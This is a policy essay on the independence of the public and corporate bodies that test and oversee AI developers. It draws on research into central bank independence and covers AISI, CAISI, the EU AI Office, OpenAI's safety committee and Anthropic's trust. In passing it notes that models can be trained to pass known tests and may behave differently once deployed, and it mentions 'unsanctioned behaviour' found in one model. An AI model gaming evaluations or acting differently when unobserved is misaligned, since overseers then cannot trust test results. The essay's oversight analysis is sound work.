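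Pearlman and Sarantis also mention that the 1991 index may be better than its rivals because an earlier study of inflation got more significant results with it. This is a poor reason to choose an index. If ten indices contained only noise, and their errors were independent, there would be a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one had a significant link with inflation at the 5 percent level.

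Cukierman and colleagues built an overall index of independence and, as they acknowledged, set its weights at the values that best predicted inflation. The index's correlation with those inflation rates is therefore partly automatic and would need to be tested on new data. Their questionnaire for central bank specialists was the best predictor of inflation in a sample of 22 countries, but it has a similar weakness. It included a question about how much priority the bank gave to stable prices in practice, and a specialist who knew that inflation was low could easily have answered that the priority was high.

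Random coding errors have the opposite effect and make a real link look weaker. In a simple comparison,

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + E)

where V is the genuine variation in independence and E is the variation that comes from random errors. If a quarter of the total variation is error, a true difference of 4 points of inflation will look like 3. Adding other variables usually makes this worse, because they account for some of the genuine variation but none of the random error. Part of the decline that Campillo and Miron found could have come from this.

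Such errors were common. According to Pearlman and Sarantis, Mangano found that the two leading indices disagreed in nearly 60 percent of countries about whether the central bank could legally buy new debt directly from the government. That rule belongs to the lending group, the only part of the 1992 index that seemed to matter. Random errors could therefore have hidden a stronger effect, while scores influenced by known results could have created a false one. The published coefficients don't show which problem was larger.

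The best-supported finding is that legal independence tends to go with lower inflation where governments generally obey the law, particularly if the law restricts lending to the government. Reforms seem to lower inflation where politicians face moderate constraints. There is only weak evidence that rules on appointment and dismissal lower inflation by themselves, and a strong statute predicts very little where the government ignores it.

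### Regulators have no inflation rate

A good result is harder to define for regulators. If an independent regulator cuts the fee that telephone companies pay to connect calls to a rival's network, new companies can compete more easily and calls may become cheaper. But the network's owner earns less and may spend less on improving it. Whether the regulator did well depends on how much cheap calls matter compared with better networks later. Electricity regulators face a similar choice between low prices now and enough power stations in ten years.

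A researcher who can choose among prices, investment and reliability has more chances to find a favourable result. Other changes can also affect these outcomes. Gilardi found that telecommunications and electricity regulators had the most legal independence, and governments often created them while opening these markets to competition. Researchers might then credit independence for a fall in prices caused by competition or new technology. Hanretty and Koop warned that if an index also gives points for a regulator's powers, those powers become another possible explanation.

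Researchers can get a clearer answer by looking where the temptation to interfere is greatest. A government that still owns the old telephone monopoly profits from high connection fees, so it has a strong reason to pressure the regulator. If legal independence works, it should lower fees more in those countries than in countries where the state has sold its shares. Finding this pattern would be better evidence than finding only a correlation between independent regulators and low fees. A similar test for AI might compare how review bodies behave when a company faces a close competitor and when it doesn't.

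### Why AI safety is harder to test

Despite these problems, economists could at least argue about the same numbers. Governments publish inflation figures every month or quarter, usually through a statistics office rather than the central bank they are used to judge. Most economists accept roughly the same way of measuring inflation, and the data cover many countries over several decades. Campillo and Miron could plot average inflation for 110 countries, and Cukierman and colleagues had 214 observations for their main test.

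AI safety has no outcome measure that is nearly as good. A strict review body may find and report safety incidents that a weak one would miss, so a company with better oversight could have a worse incident record. The number of delayed releases measures what the reviewers did, but it doesn't show whether a delay prevented a disaster or achieved nothing. Test results are more promising if an outside body gives every developer's models the same tests. But a developer can train its models to do well on a known test, and a model may behave differently once customers use it.

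The harms that matter most are also rare, unlike inflation, which every country has every year. If having a strong review body rather than a weak one cut a developer's annual chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the benefit would be large. But a researcher would need about 2,300 years of data from developers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With five developers in each group, collecting that data would take more than 450 years.

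There are too few leading developers to separate the effect of a charter from the effects of other differences between them. Reverse causation is also likely. A company that has just had a serious accident may respond by strengthening its safety board, just as some governments may have made their central banks independent because inflation was high. The companies with the strongest boards could then have the worst safety records for a few years.

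A better measure would help, but it could also distort what review bodies do. A Cato Institute article on central bank independence argues that rich countries' strong emphasis on independence led to a narrow view of what central banks were for, and left them unaware of risks to the financial system before the financial crisis. An AI review body judged mainly on one published safety score might likewise improve that score while paying less attention to dangers it doesn't cover.

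## How independent are the public bodies that test and supervise AI?

The two best-known public testing bodies have almost no legal protection from their governments. No statute establishes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so their governments can rename, move or redirect them by announcement. Both also need developers to give them access to models. The European Union's AI Office can fine developers that refuse to cooperate, but it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no legal protection from it.

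### What the founding texts provide

Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced the British institute on 26 October 2023 (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Its founding text, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2023), is a command paper, a policy document that a minister presents to Parliament and that has no force of law. DSIT housed the institute until July 2026, when the Prime Minister moved it to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*).

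The director of the AI Security Institute is a civil servant who leads it jointly with a chief research officer. The institute's job advertisement *Director AISI* (June 2026) gives a minimum of three years in the post but says this is "an expectation only" and binds neither side. The chair's position was even less secure. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists three consecutive appointments of about 18, 2 and 10 months. The government also controls the institute's funding, and in October 2026 it announced another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

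CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to NIST (2025), the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI "under the direction of President Trump". The department also chooses the director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that in spring 2026 the department picked one candidate, then replaced him with another while he was still being onboarded. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* notes that members of both chambers of Congress have introduced bills to authorise CAISI in statute.

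The European Commission created the AI Office within its digital policy department by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted later that year, defines the office as a function of the Commission and gives the Commission power to supervise general-purpose models. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the office and can alert it to dangerous models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

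In the table, "absent" means the body's founding text contains no such rule. Article numbers refer to the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office | EU scientific panel | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Command paper; DSIT | Commerce Secretary's announcement; NIST | Commission decision of 24 January 2024 | Article 68 | Article 70 and national law |
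| Who appoints | Civil service, by open competition; AI Security Institute | Commerce Department; Mitchell | Commission; EU Staff Regulations | Commission; Article 68 | Absent, left to national law; Article 70 |
| Term | Absent, three years expected; AI Security Institute | Absent, no statute; Federation of American Scientists | Absent; Commission decision | 24 months, renewable; Implementing Regulation 2025/454 | Absent, left to national law; Article 70 |
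| Protection from dismissal | Absent, no statute; DSIT | Absent, no statute; Federation of American Scientists | Weak, since the Commission may retire a director "in the interests of the service"; Staff Regulations, Article 50 | Absent from the Act; Article 68 | Absent, left to national law; Article 70 |
| Who can overrule or redirect | Prime Minister and responsible minister; UK government | President and Commerce Secretary; NIST | Commission; Article 3 | Commission, which need not act on an alert; Article 90 | Commission, for measures it finds unjustified; Article 81 |
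| Who sets the budget | Government; The Straits Times | Congress, through NIST; appropriations acts | Parliament and Council; EU treaties | Absent, no budget of its own; Article 68 | Member state, which must provide adequate resources; Article 70 |

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". However, it leaves each country to decide who appoints their heads, how long they serve, and the grounds for dismissing them. It also does not forbid the authorities from taking instructions, though it forbids the experts on its scientific panel from doing so.

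The Act is much stricter about AI used by police, border agencies and courts. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises such systems must be a data protection authority or meet the same conditions. Its members must be appointed for at least four years and take no instructions. A government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job.

These conditions also make it harder to remove an official by reorganising the office. Hungary ended its data protection supervisor's term early by replacing his office with a new authority, and in *Commission v Hungary* (2014) the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this violated the supervisor's independence. The British institute had no comparable legal protection when the Prime Minister broke up the department it belonged to.

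### How governments have redirected them

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a written statement to Parliament (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). He presented the new name as a better description of what the staff already did. He wrote that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or bias, and he announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. This shows that a minister can restate the institute's mission without a vote in Parliament, even if its priorities in this case stayed much the same.

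On the same occasion, the UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic that included exploring how AI could transform public services. The department responsible for the institute was therefore seeking a partnership with a company whose models the institute tests. The conflict remains after the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which now also leads on AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that civil servants used, the Cabinet Office might prefer a quiet fix to a critical report.

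The move was also quick. The institute advertised for a director in June 2026, when the post was still in DSIT. By the time it named Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI, DSIT no longer existed (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

Its directors' departures are weaker evidence of political control. Two left between November 2023 and August 2026, a turnover rate of about 0.73 a year, nearly four times the average Hanretty and Koop found for European regulators. But the first was promoted to interim director general for AI in the parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The second was an interim director who returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Neither departure looks like a punishment, and Hogarth stayed on as chair after the change of government in 2024.

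The changes at CAISI look more political. The 2025 reform dropped "safety" from the institute's name and made the institute what NIST called "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the directorship almost immediately after getting it. MeriTalk's *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said only that the department had decided to go in another direction.

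Burns's removal seems to have depended on the White House's view of his past employer. A government could reasonably worry about putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing that developer's models, but a conflict-of-interest rule would apply to every developer and could allow recusal. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department gave CyberScoop no further details about why he left, and NIST's director took over as acting head.

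A dispute over publication may matter more than either departure. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), one of the two, decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Later that month, Republican Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing "to the extent possible".

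CAISI cannot block a release, so most of its public influence comes from what it publishes. If the reports are correct, the order is a very strong form of override, even though CAISI can still test models and reach its own conclusions.

The EU's powers over developers are harder to change than either institute's mission. The Commission can reorganise the AI Office by its own decision, but only the European Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council can amend the AI Act.

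### Who controls access to the models

Narayan (2025), then a minister in DSIT, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, so voluntary access has led to substantial testing. The government paid for this work and in 2023 promised the institute priority access to public supercomputers, which should make the institute less dependent on developers for computing power.

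The AI Security Institute relies on developers for some of its expertise. According to the institute, its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has ties to both a developer and the head of government. She used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser and began dividing her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

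Outsiders know little about what AISI is allowed to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that developers usually give outside assessors access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. AISI shares the problems it finds with the developers, who try to fix them. It has also published unwelcome findings, such as unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so developers do not suppress everything, but readers cannot tell what its reports leave out.

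It is also hard to tell which developers refuse access. A member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute their latest models before release, and Narayan (2026) replied, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. Anyone measuring the institute's independence from developers would need this information.

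A foreign government can also restrict access. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

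According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a US official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. That is consistent with the policy if American testers had finished with Astra first, but the sources don't show whether they had.

De Zoete told a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the US had received Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If so, Anthropic had not singled out the institute for being a tough critic. On 12 October Narayan announced that testing had resumed and now included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported. The interruption was short, but a stronger British charter would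 not have prevented it, because the developers and their models were in another country.

The AI Office has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and require access to the model, including its source code. From August 2026 it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the office less dependent on developers' goodwill, though a developer could still delay or keep a model out of the European market.

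### Close to ministers or protected from them

There are good reasons to keep a testing body close to government. Someone judging whether a model could help build a biological weapon may need secret information that only defence and intelligence agencies have, and AISI works with both. AISI's director also advises ministers directly, which could save time in an emergency.

Political support also brings money. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the government's backing for AISI at £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure probably covers several years, so the two are not directly comparable, but the Federation of American Scientists also estimates CAISI's budget at about a tenth of AISI's. CAISI is just as much a part of its government as AISI, so being close to ministers helps a testing body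 only while they value its work.

The main argument for a statute is that this support could disappear just when the institute's findings become inconvenient. UK proposals differ on what kind of body the institute should become. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* would make AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers but would not let it regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make it an "independent" regulator under DSIT, with power to enforce safety standards.

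The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator could delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee also objects that nobody has statutory powers to access models.

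Arm's-length status alone would protect AISI from ministers but leave it dependent on developers for access to models. The committee's plan would deal with that dependence, but ministers could still reorganise the institute that supplied the evidence unless the bill also protected it. A law could give the institute a right of access to models and a duty to publish its findings, with narrow exceptions for secrets. That would protect the findings while leaving the institute close enough to government to receive classified information. Congress could do the same for CAISI, although *Trump v. Slaughter* may limit how far it could protect the director's job.

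A statute could also make AISI more accountable. In September 2026 the committee's chair, Byrne, complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Parliament thus had trouble reaching a body that was close to ministers. Gilardi's index would rate AISI as more independent for having few duties to Parliament, which seems wrong when its main weakness is its dependence on ministers.

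### Scoring these bodies

Nobody seems to have published a legal index of AI regulators yet. A survey of AI institutes in twenty jurisdictions comes close, but it covers the institutes' powers more than their independence.

The 1992 central bank scales give a rough idea of what an index might show. CAISI's director would score 0 for term, appointment and the final word in a conflict, and 0 or 0.17 for dismissal, for a mean of at most 0.04. AISI's director would score about the same, although the scales don't cover appointment by civil service competition, which gives ministers less control than direct appointment.

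A European authority that supervises police use of AI would score much higher. If the government appointed its members for the minimum four years, the authority would score 0.25 for term, 0.25 for appointment, 0.83 for dismissal and 1.00 for the final word, with a mean of 0.58. For most other national authorities, a coder could not compute a score from the AI Act and would have to read the laws of 27 countries.

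The same scales would also give the AI Office a low score. If they included an item on whether a body has a legal right to test models, the AI Office would score well and AISI would get 0, even though AISI has tested far more models than most public bodies. Another item could cover whether the body can publish without the developer's consent.

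## What can developers' safety boards and trusts do, and what have they done?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a release itself, but it can elect and remove directors who could. There is little public evidence of either body resisting management. The chair of OpenAI's committee testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and the trust's known acts are all appointments. The clearest confrontation between an AI developer's board and its chief executive took place in November 2023, before OpenAI had a safety committee, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he was reinstated within a week.

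### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the board's six seats, and the other four directors voted to remove Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

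Few review bodies have had stronger legal protection than this board. The directors chose their own successors, which scores 1.00 on the 1992 central bank scales. Only their fellow directors could remove them (0.67), and no manager or investor had a legal right to reverse their decisions (1.00). These three scores average 0.89, compared with 0.58 for the European authorities that supervise police use of AI.

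This protection didn't prevent the decision from being reversed. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Many employees had money at stake too, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

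Reversing the decision didn't require anyone to break the nonprofit's rules. The directors could lawfully have refused, but they would then have controlled a company without most of its staff. None of the legal indices has an item for this kind of override, probably because central banks and regulators don't face the threat of having nearly all their staff hired away in a weekend.

The case is a poor test of a safety veto, though. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the dispute did concern the board's ability to oversee safety, even though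 it wasn't about a particular model.

The old board also explained very little in public, so employees had few reasons to take its side. Delaying one model by a month, with published reasons, would hurt employees much less than losing a popular chief executive and a chance to sell their shares. The episode is strong evidence that a board with full legal power can still be unable to remove a chief executive. It is weaker evidence about the smaller decisions a safety committee would normally make.

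### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began with very little independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, so six of the nine worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, which also included Altman. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating OpenAI's safety processes.

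One of the resulting recommendations was to make the committee more independent. OpenAI accepted it in September 2024 and named four members who were not employees: Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, as chair; D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. By then the committee had reviewed the safety results for OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI also made the committee responsible for approving a new framework with criteria for releasing models.

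The power to approve criteria could matter as much as a veto, because the criteria determine which models become controversial. But approving them could also restrict the committee later. If the members approve a lenient test and a worrying model passes it, management can reply that the model met the committee's own standard.

The committee's present powers come mostly from a deal with two state attorneys general in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' profits against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to oppose the change. They agreed not to, on conditions that included the following:

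- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and not to the company.
- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may observe the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not weigh investors' financial interests.
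- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

The second condition deals with lenient criteria. The deal also gives the committee a powerful outsider with a reason to defend it, which the 2023 board lacked. If management ignored an order to halt a release, an attorney general could take OpenAI to court. Posen thought central banks needed similar support from the financial sector, but an attorney general is an elected politician with other priorities and may not act.

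The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. Only the chair is certain to be outside the company's board. Other members may hear the commercial case for a release as company directors and then judge its safety as committee members. The rule that they must consider only the mission is hard to enforce because nobody can easily prove what a director considered.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 is some evidence that the foundation wants a critical committee. When he joined, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. With these views, he seems unlikely to approve every release without argument, but he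 is one of several members.

Christiano's recusals apply only to his post at CAISI, so he can still help decide whether OpenAI releases a model. CAISI, however, loses his advice even on the models of OpenAI's competitors.

It is harder to find out what the committee has done. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. His later testimony about two requests for delay is therefore valuable, but a request is weaker than an order, and the requests would show less influence if management had already planned to wait.

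OpenAI also paused parts of its training several times in 2026, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. OpenAI announced the pauses as company decisions. The committee may have demanded, approved or merely heard about them. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI sometimes holds back its own work, but unless someone establishes the committee's role, they don't show that it can force the company to do so.

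### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to that legal form. In 2023 Anthropic created a class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. The stock pays nothing, but it lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number of directors under this power grew as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

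According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

Anthropic's trust has no role in approving models. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing for its stock market listing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) adds that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a release, the trustees would have to learn about the problem, then persuade the directors they had elected or replace them. Those directors would then have to win a board vote and order management to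 stop the release.

This process is probably too slow for a dispute about a model due out next week, but it suits a longer disagreement about the company's direction. The trust gets advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but an ordinary product launch is not one of them.

So far the trust has mostly made appointments. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, also seems to hold a board seat filled by the trust. The trustees also chose a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic announced in January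 2026.

thezvi, who wrote a long critical commentary on the filing, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. The appointments support him, since none of these directors made a career in AI safety. On the other hand, Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to test its products for safety before selling them, which may be useful experience. Anthropic itself describes the trust's job as selecting directors and giving advice, so the company and its critic disagree less about what the trust does than about whether it is enough.

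### Who controls the board

For most of 2026, the trust didn't have a working majority on Anthropic's board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

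With three directors on each side, Amodei could have won any vote that divided the board along these lines, because as chief executive he had the power to break ties. The trust had gained its fourth director, Narasimhan, only in April, so all four of its seats were filled for less than seven weeks. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by choosing a replacement. Their slowness suggests that they didn't expect a serious conflict with management or that they struggled to find someone suitable.

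Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must submit before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. The filing describes five classes of stock, which separate voting power from financial ownership:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One vote per share; 49.9% of votes on general matters in total | Yes |
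| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company formed by Anthropic's seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No |

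The trust and the founders thus together elect the whole board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore decide any general vote of stockholders, even if every other investor disagrees. If the founders do not reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of Class A. Selling more stock to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent.

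The trust may not be able to fill all its seats alone. In thezvi's reading, one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the others, and filling it reportedly requires a committee's consent. If so, on a board of seven with four Class T seats, the trust could fill only three by itself, one short of a majority, and its control of the company would depend on who sat on the committee.

The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their share of the equity. Financial Express lists Class A holdings for them that total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. At the offering price of $83, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, these holdings were worth about $141 billion, or roughly 9 percent of the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. The remaining 20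 percent would still be worth about $4 billion per founder. The trustees are meant to have no such financial interest in the share price.

The new structure is now in place, since the offering closed on 20 November 2026, the day after trading began. Anthropic also sold about $26 billion of Class N stock to seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). These companies can't outvote the founders or the trust, but those that supply chips and computing power can pressure Anthropic in other ways.

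### Who can overrule the trust

Before the offering, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation did not allow the trust's stock to become ordinary stock unless the trust consented. An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, reached the same conclusion, although its author found this so odd that he suspected a misunderstanding. But Anthropic had also described a failsafe in the separate trust agreement that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

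Anthropic had published neither the size of that supermajority nor the trust agreement. Loops also noticed that the certificate refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Anyone who scored the trust from the certificate alone could easily have overestimated how much protection it provided.

According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust after the offering. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This arrangement protects the trust from outside investors better than a failsafe relying on stockholders in general would, but it protects the trust much less from management, since the founders include the chief executive and the president.

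In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, executives and employees overruled the board by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, executives and employees have a legal way to do something similar, which may be an improvement because it could settle a conflict without destroying the company. Employees who have promised their shares to charity also have less to gain personally from a higher share price. Still, the trust is supposed to check the work of the same people who can overrule it, and they might agree with each other most readily when a rival is about to overtake them.

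The founders' power can expire. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins. When it ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The board then divides into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

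That change would make the trust much stronger, but five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and it would then take another year and a half. Thezvi thinks this will probably happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the trust will be at its weakest when the most dangerous decisions come up.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. A structure intended to make the board more independent has therefore allowed an executive to help choose some of its members.

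Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Neither is an employee, so the committee is more independent of management than OpenAI's was in May 2024. Its power depends on its charter. A committee that could only advise the board would be much weaker than OpenAI's present one, even if its members were more independent.

Under Delaware law, stockholders can also sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit with its public purpose. The plaintiffs must together own 2 percent of the shares in a private company, but only $2 million worth in a listed one, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. The listing has therefore made it much easier for a fund that cares about safety to bring a case. People who own no stock still can't bring one, even if an unsafe model might harm them.

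Anthropic presents all this as protection for its mission. In its filing, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that it may give up profitable opportunities for the public benefit. At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that new systems are safe, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

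The company's argument is reasonable about investors, since outside stockholders would find it very hard to force a release. But Amodei and his co-founders will largely decide whether to keep his promise, which is the problem described in the theory of credible commitment. The structure works well if the founders remain careful, but it gives much less assurance to someone who worries that they might not.

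### Scoring the two bodies

The table applies the 1992 central bank scales to the members of OpenAI's committee and to Anthropic's trustees. "Unknown" means the rule is in a document the company had not published by early October 2026.

| Rule | OpenAI's committee | Value | Anthropic's trust | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with the company's | 0.25 | The trustees themselves; loops | 1.00 |
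| Tenure | Unknown | – | One year; loops | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
| Override | Nobody in the company may reverse a halt, under the 2025 terms | 1.00 | Founders and employees together; thezvi | 0.20 |

Some of these values required judgement. The committee gets 0.25 for appointment because the foundation's board is close enough to the company's to count as its "executive". A coder who saw the foundation as a separate body that chooses its own members could give the committee 1.00. The trust gets 0.20 for override, the value for an executive that must follow a procedure, because this seems the nearest match for founders who need the employees' support.

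The trust's score of 0 for tenure is probably too low, because the other trustees, not the company, decide whether to reappoint a member. A one-year term could still discourage a trustee from confronting Anthropic when most of the others don't want to.

The size of the committee's lead over the trust in independence depends on how the coder treats unknown rules. If the coder leaves them out, the committee scores 0.63 and the trust 0.40. If the coder scores them as zero, on the view that a protection must be published to count, the committee gets 0.31 and the trust 0.30.

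How the coder treats override matters just as much. The foundation's board can change the committee's authority if it notifies California's Attorney General in advance. If the coder counts this as an override with due process, the committee's value falls from 1.00 to 0.20, and its mean excluding the unknown rules falls to 0.23, well below the trust's.

Even if the documents were complete, the two scores would measure protection for different powers, because OpenAI's committee makes decisions about models and the trust makes decisions about directors. The trustees could have secure positions and still have no say in a model's release.

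### Why an unused veto is hard to interpret

Suppose a developer's safety board has had the power to stop releases for three years and has never used it. One possible reason is agreement, where management and the board want the same level of safety, so management never proposes anything the board would reject. Another is deterrence, where management wants to take more risk but knows the board would refuse, so it fixes or withdraws a dangerous model before the board votes. The third is submission, where the board would approve whatever management proposed, perhaps because its members fear losing their seats or remember what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

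The veto makes a large difference to safety under deterrence and none under submission. Under agreement, it makes no difference now but could start to matter if management changed. In all three cases the public record is the same, with the board approving every model, so counting vetoes can't distinguish the best case from the worst.

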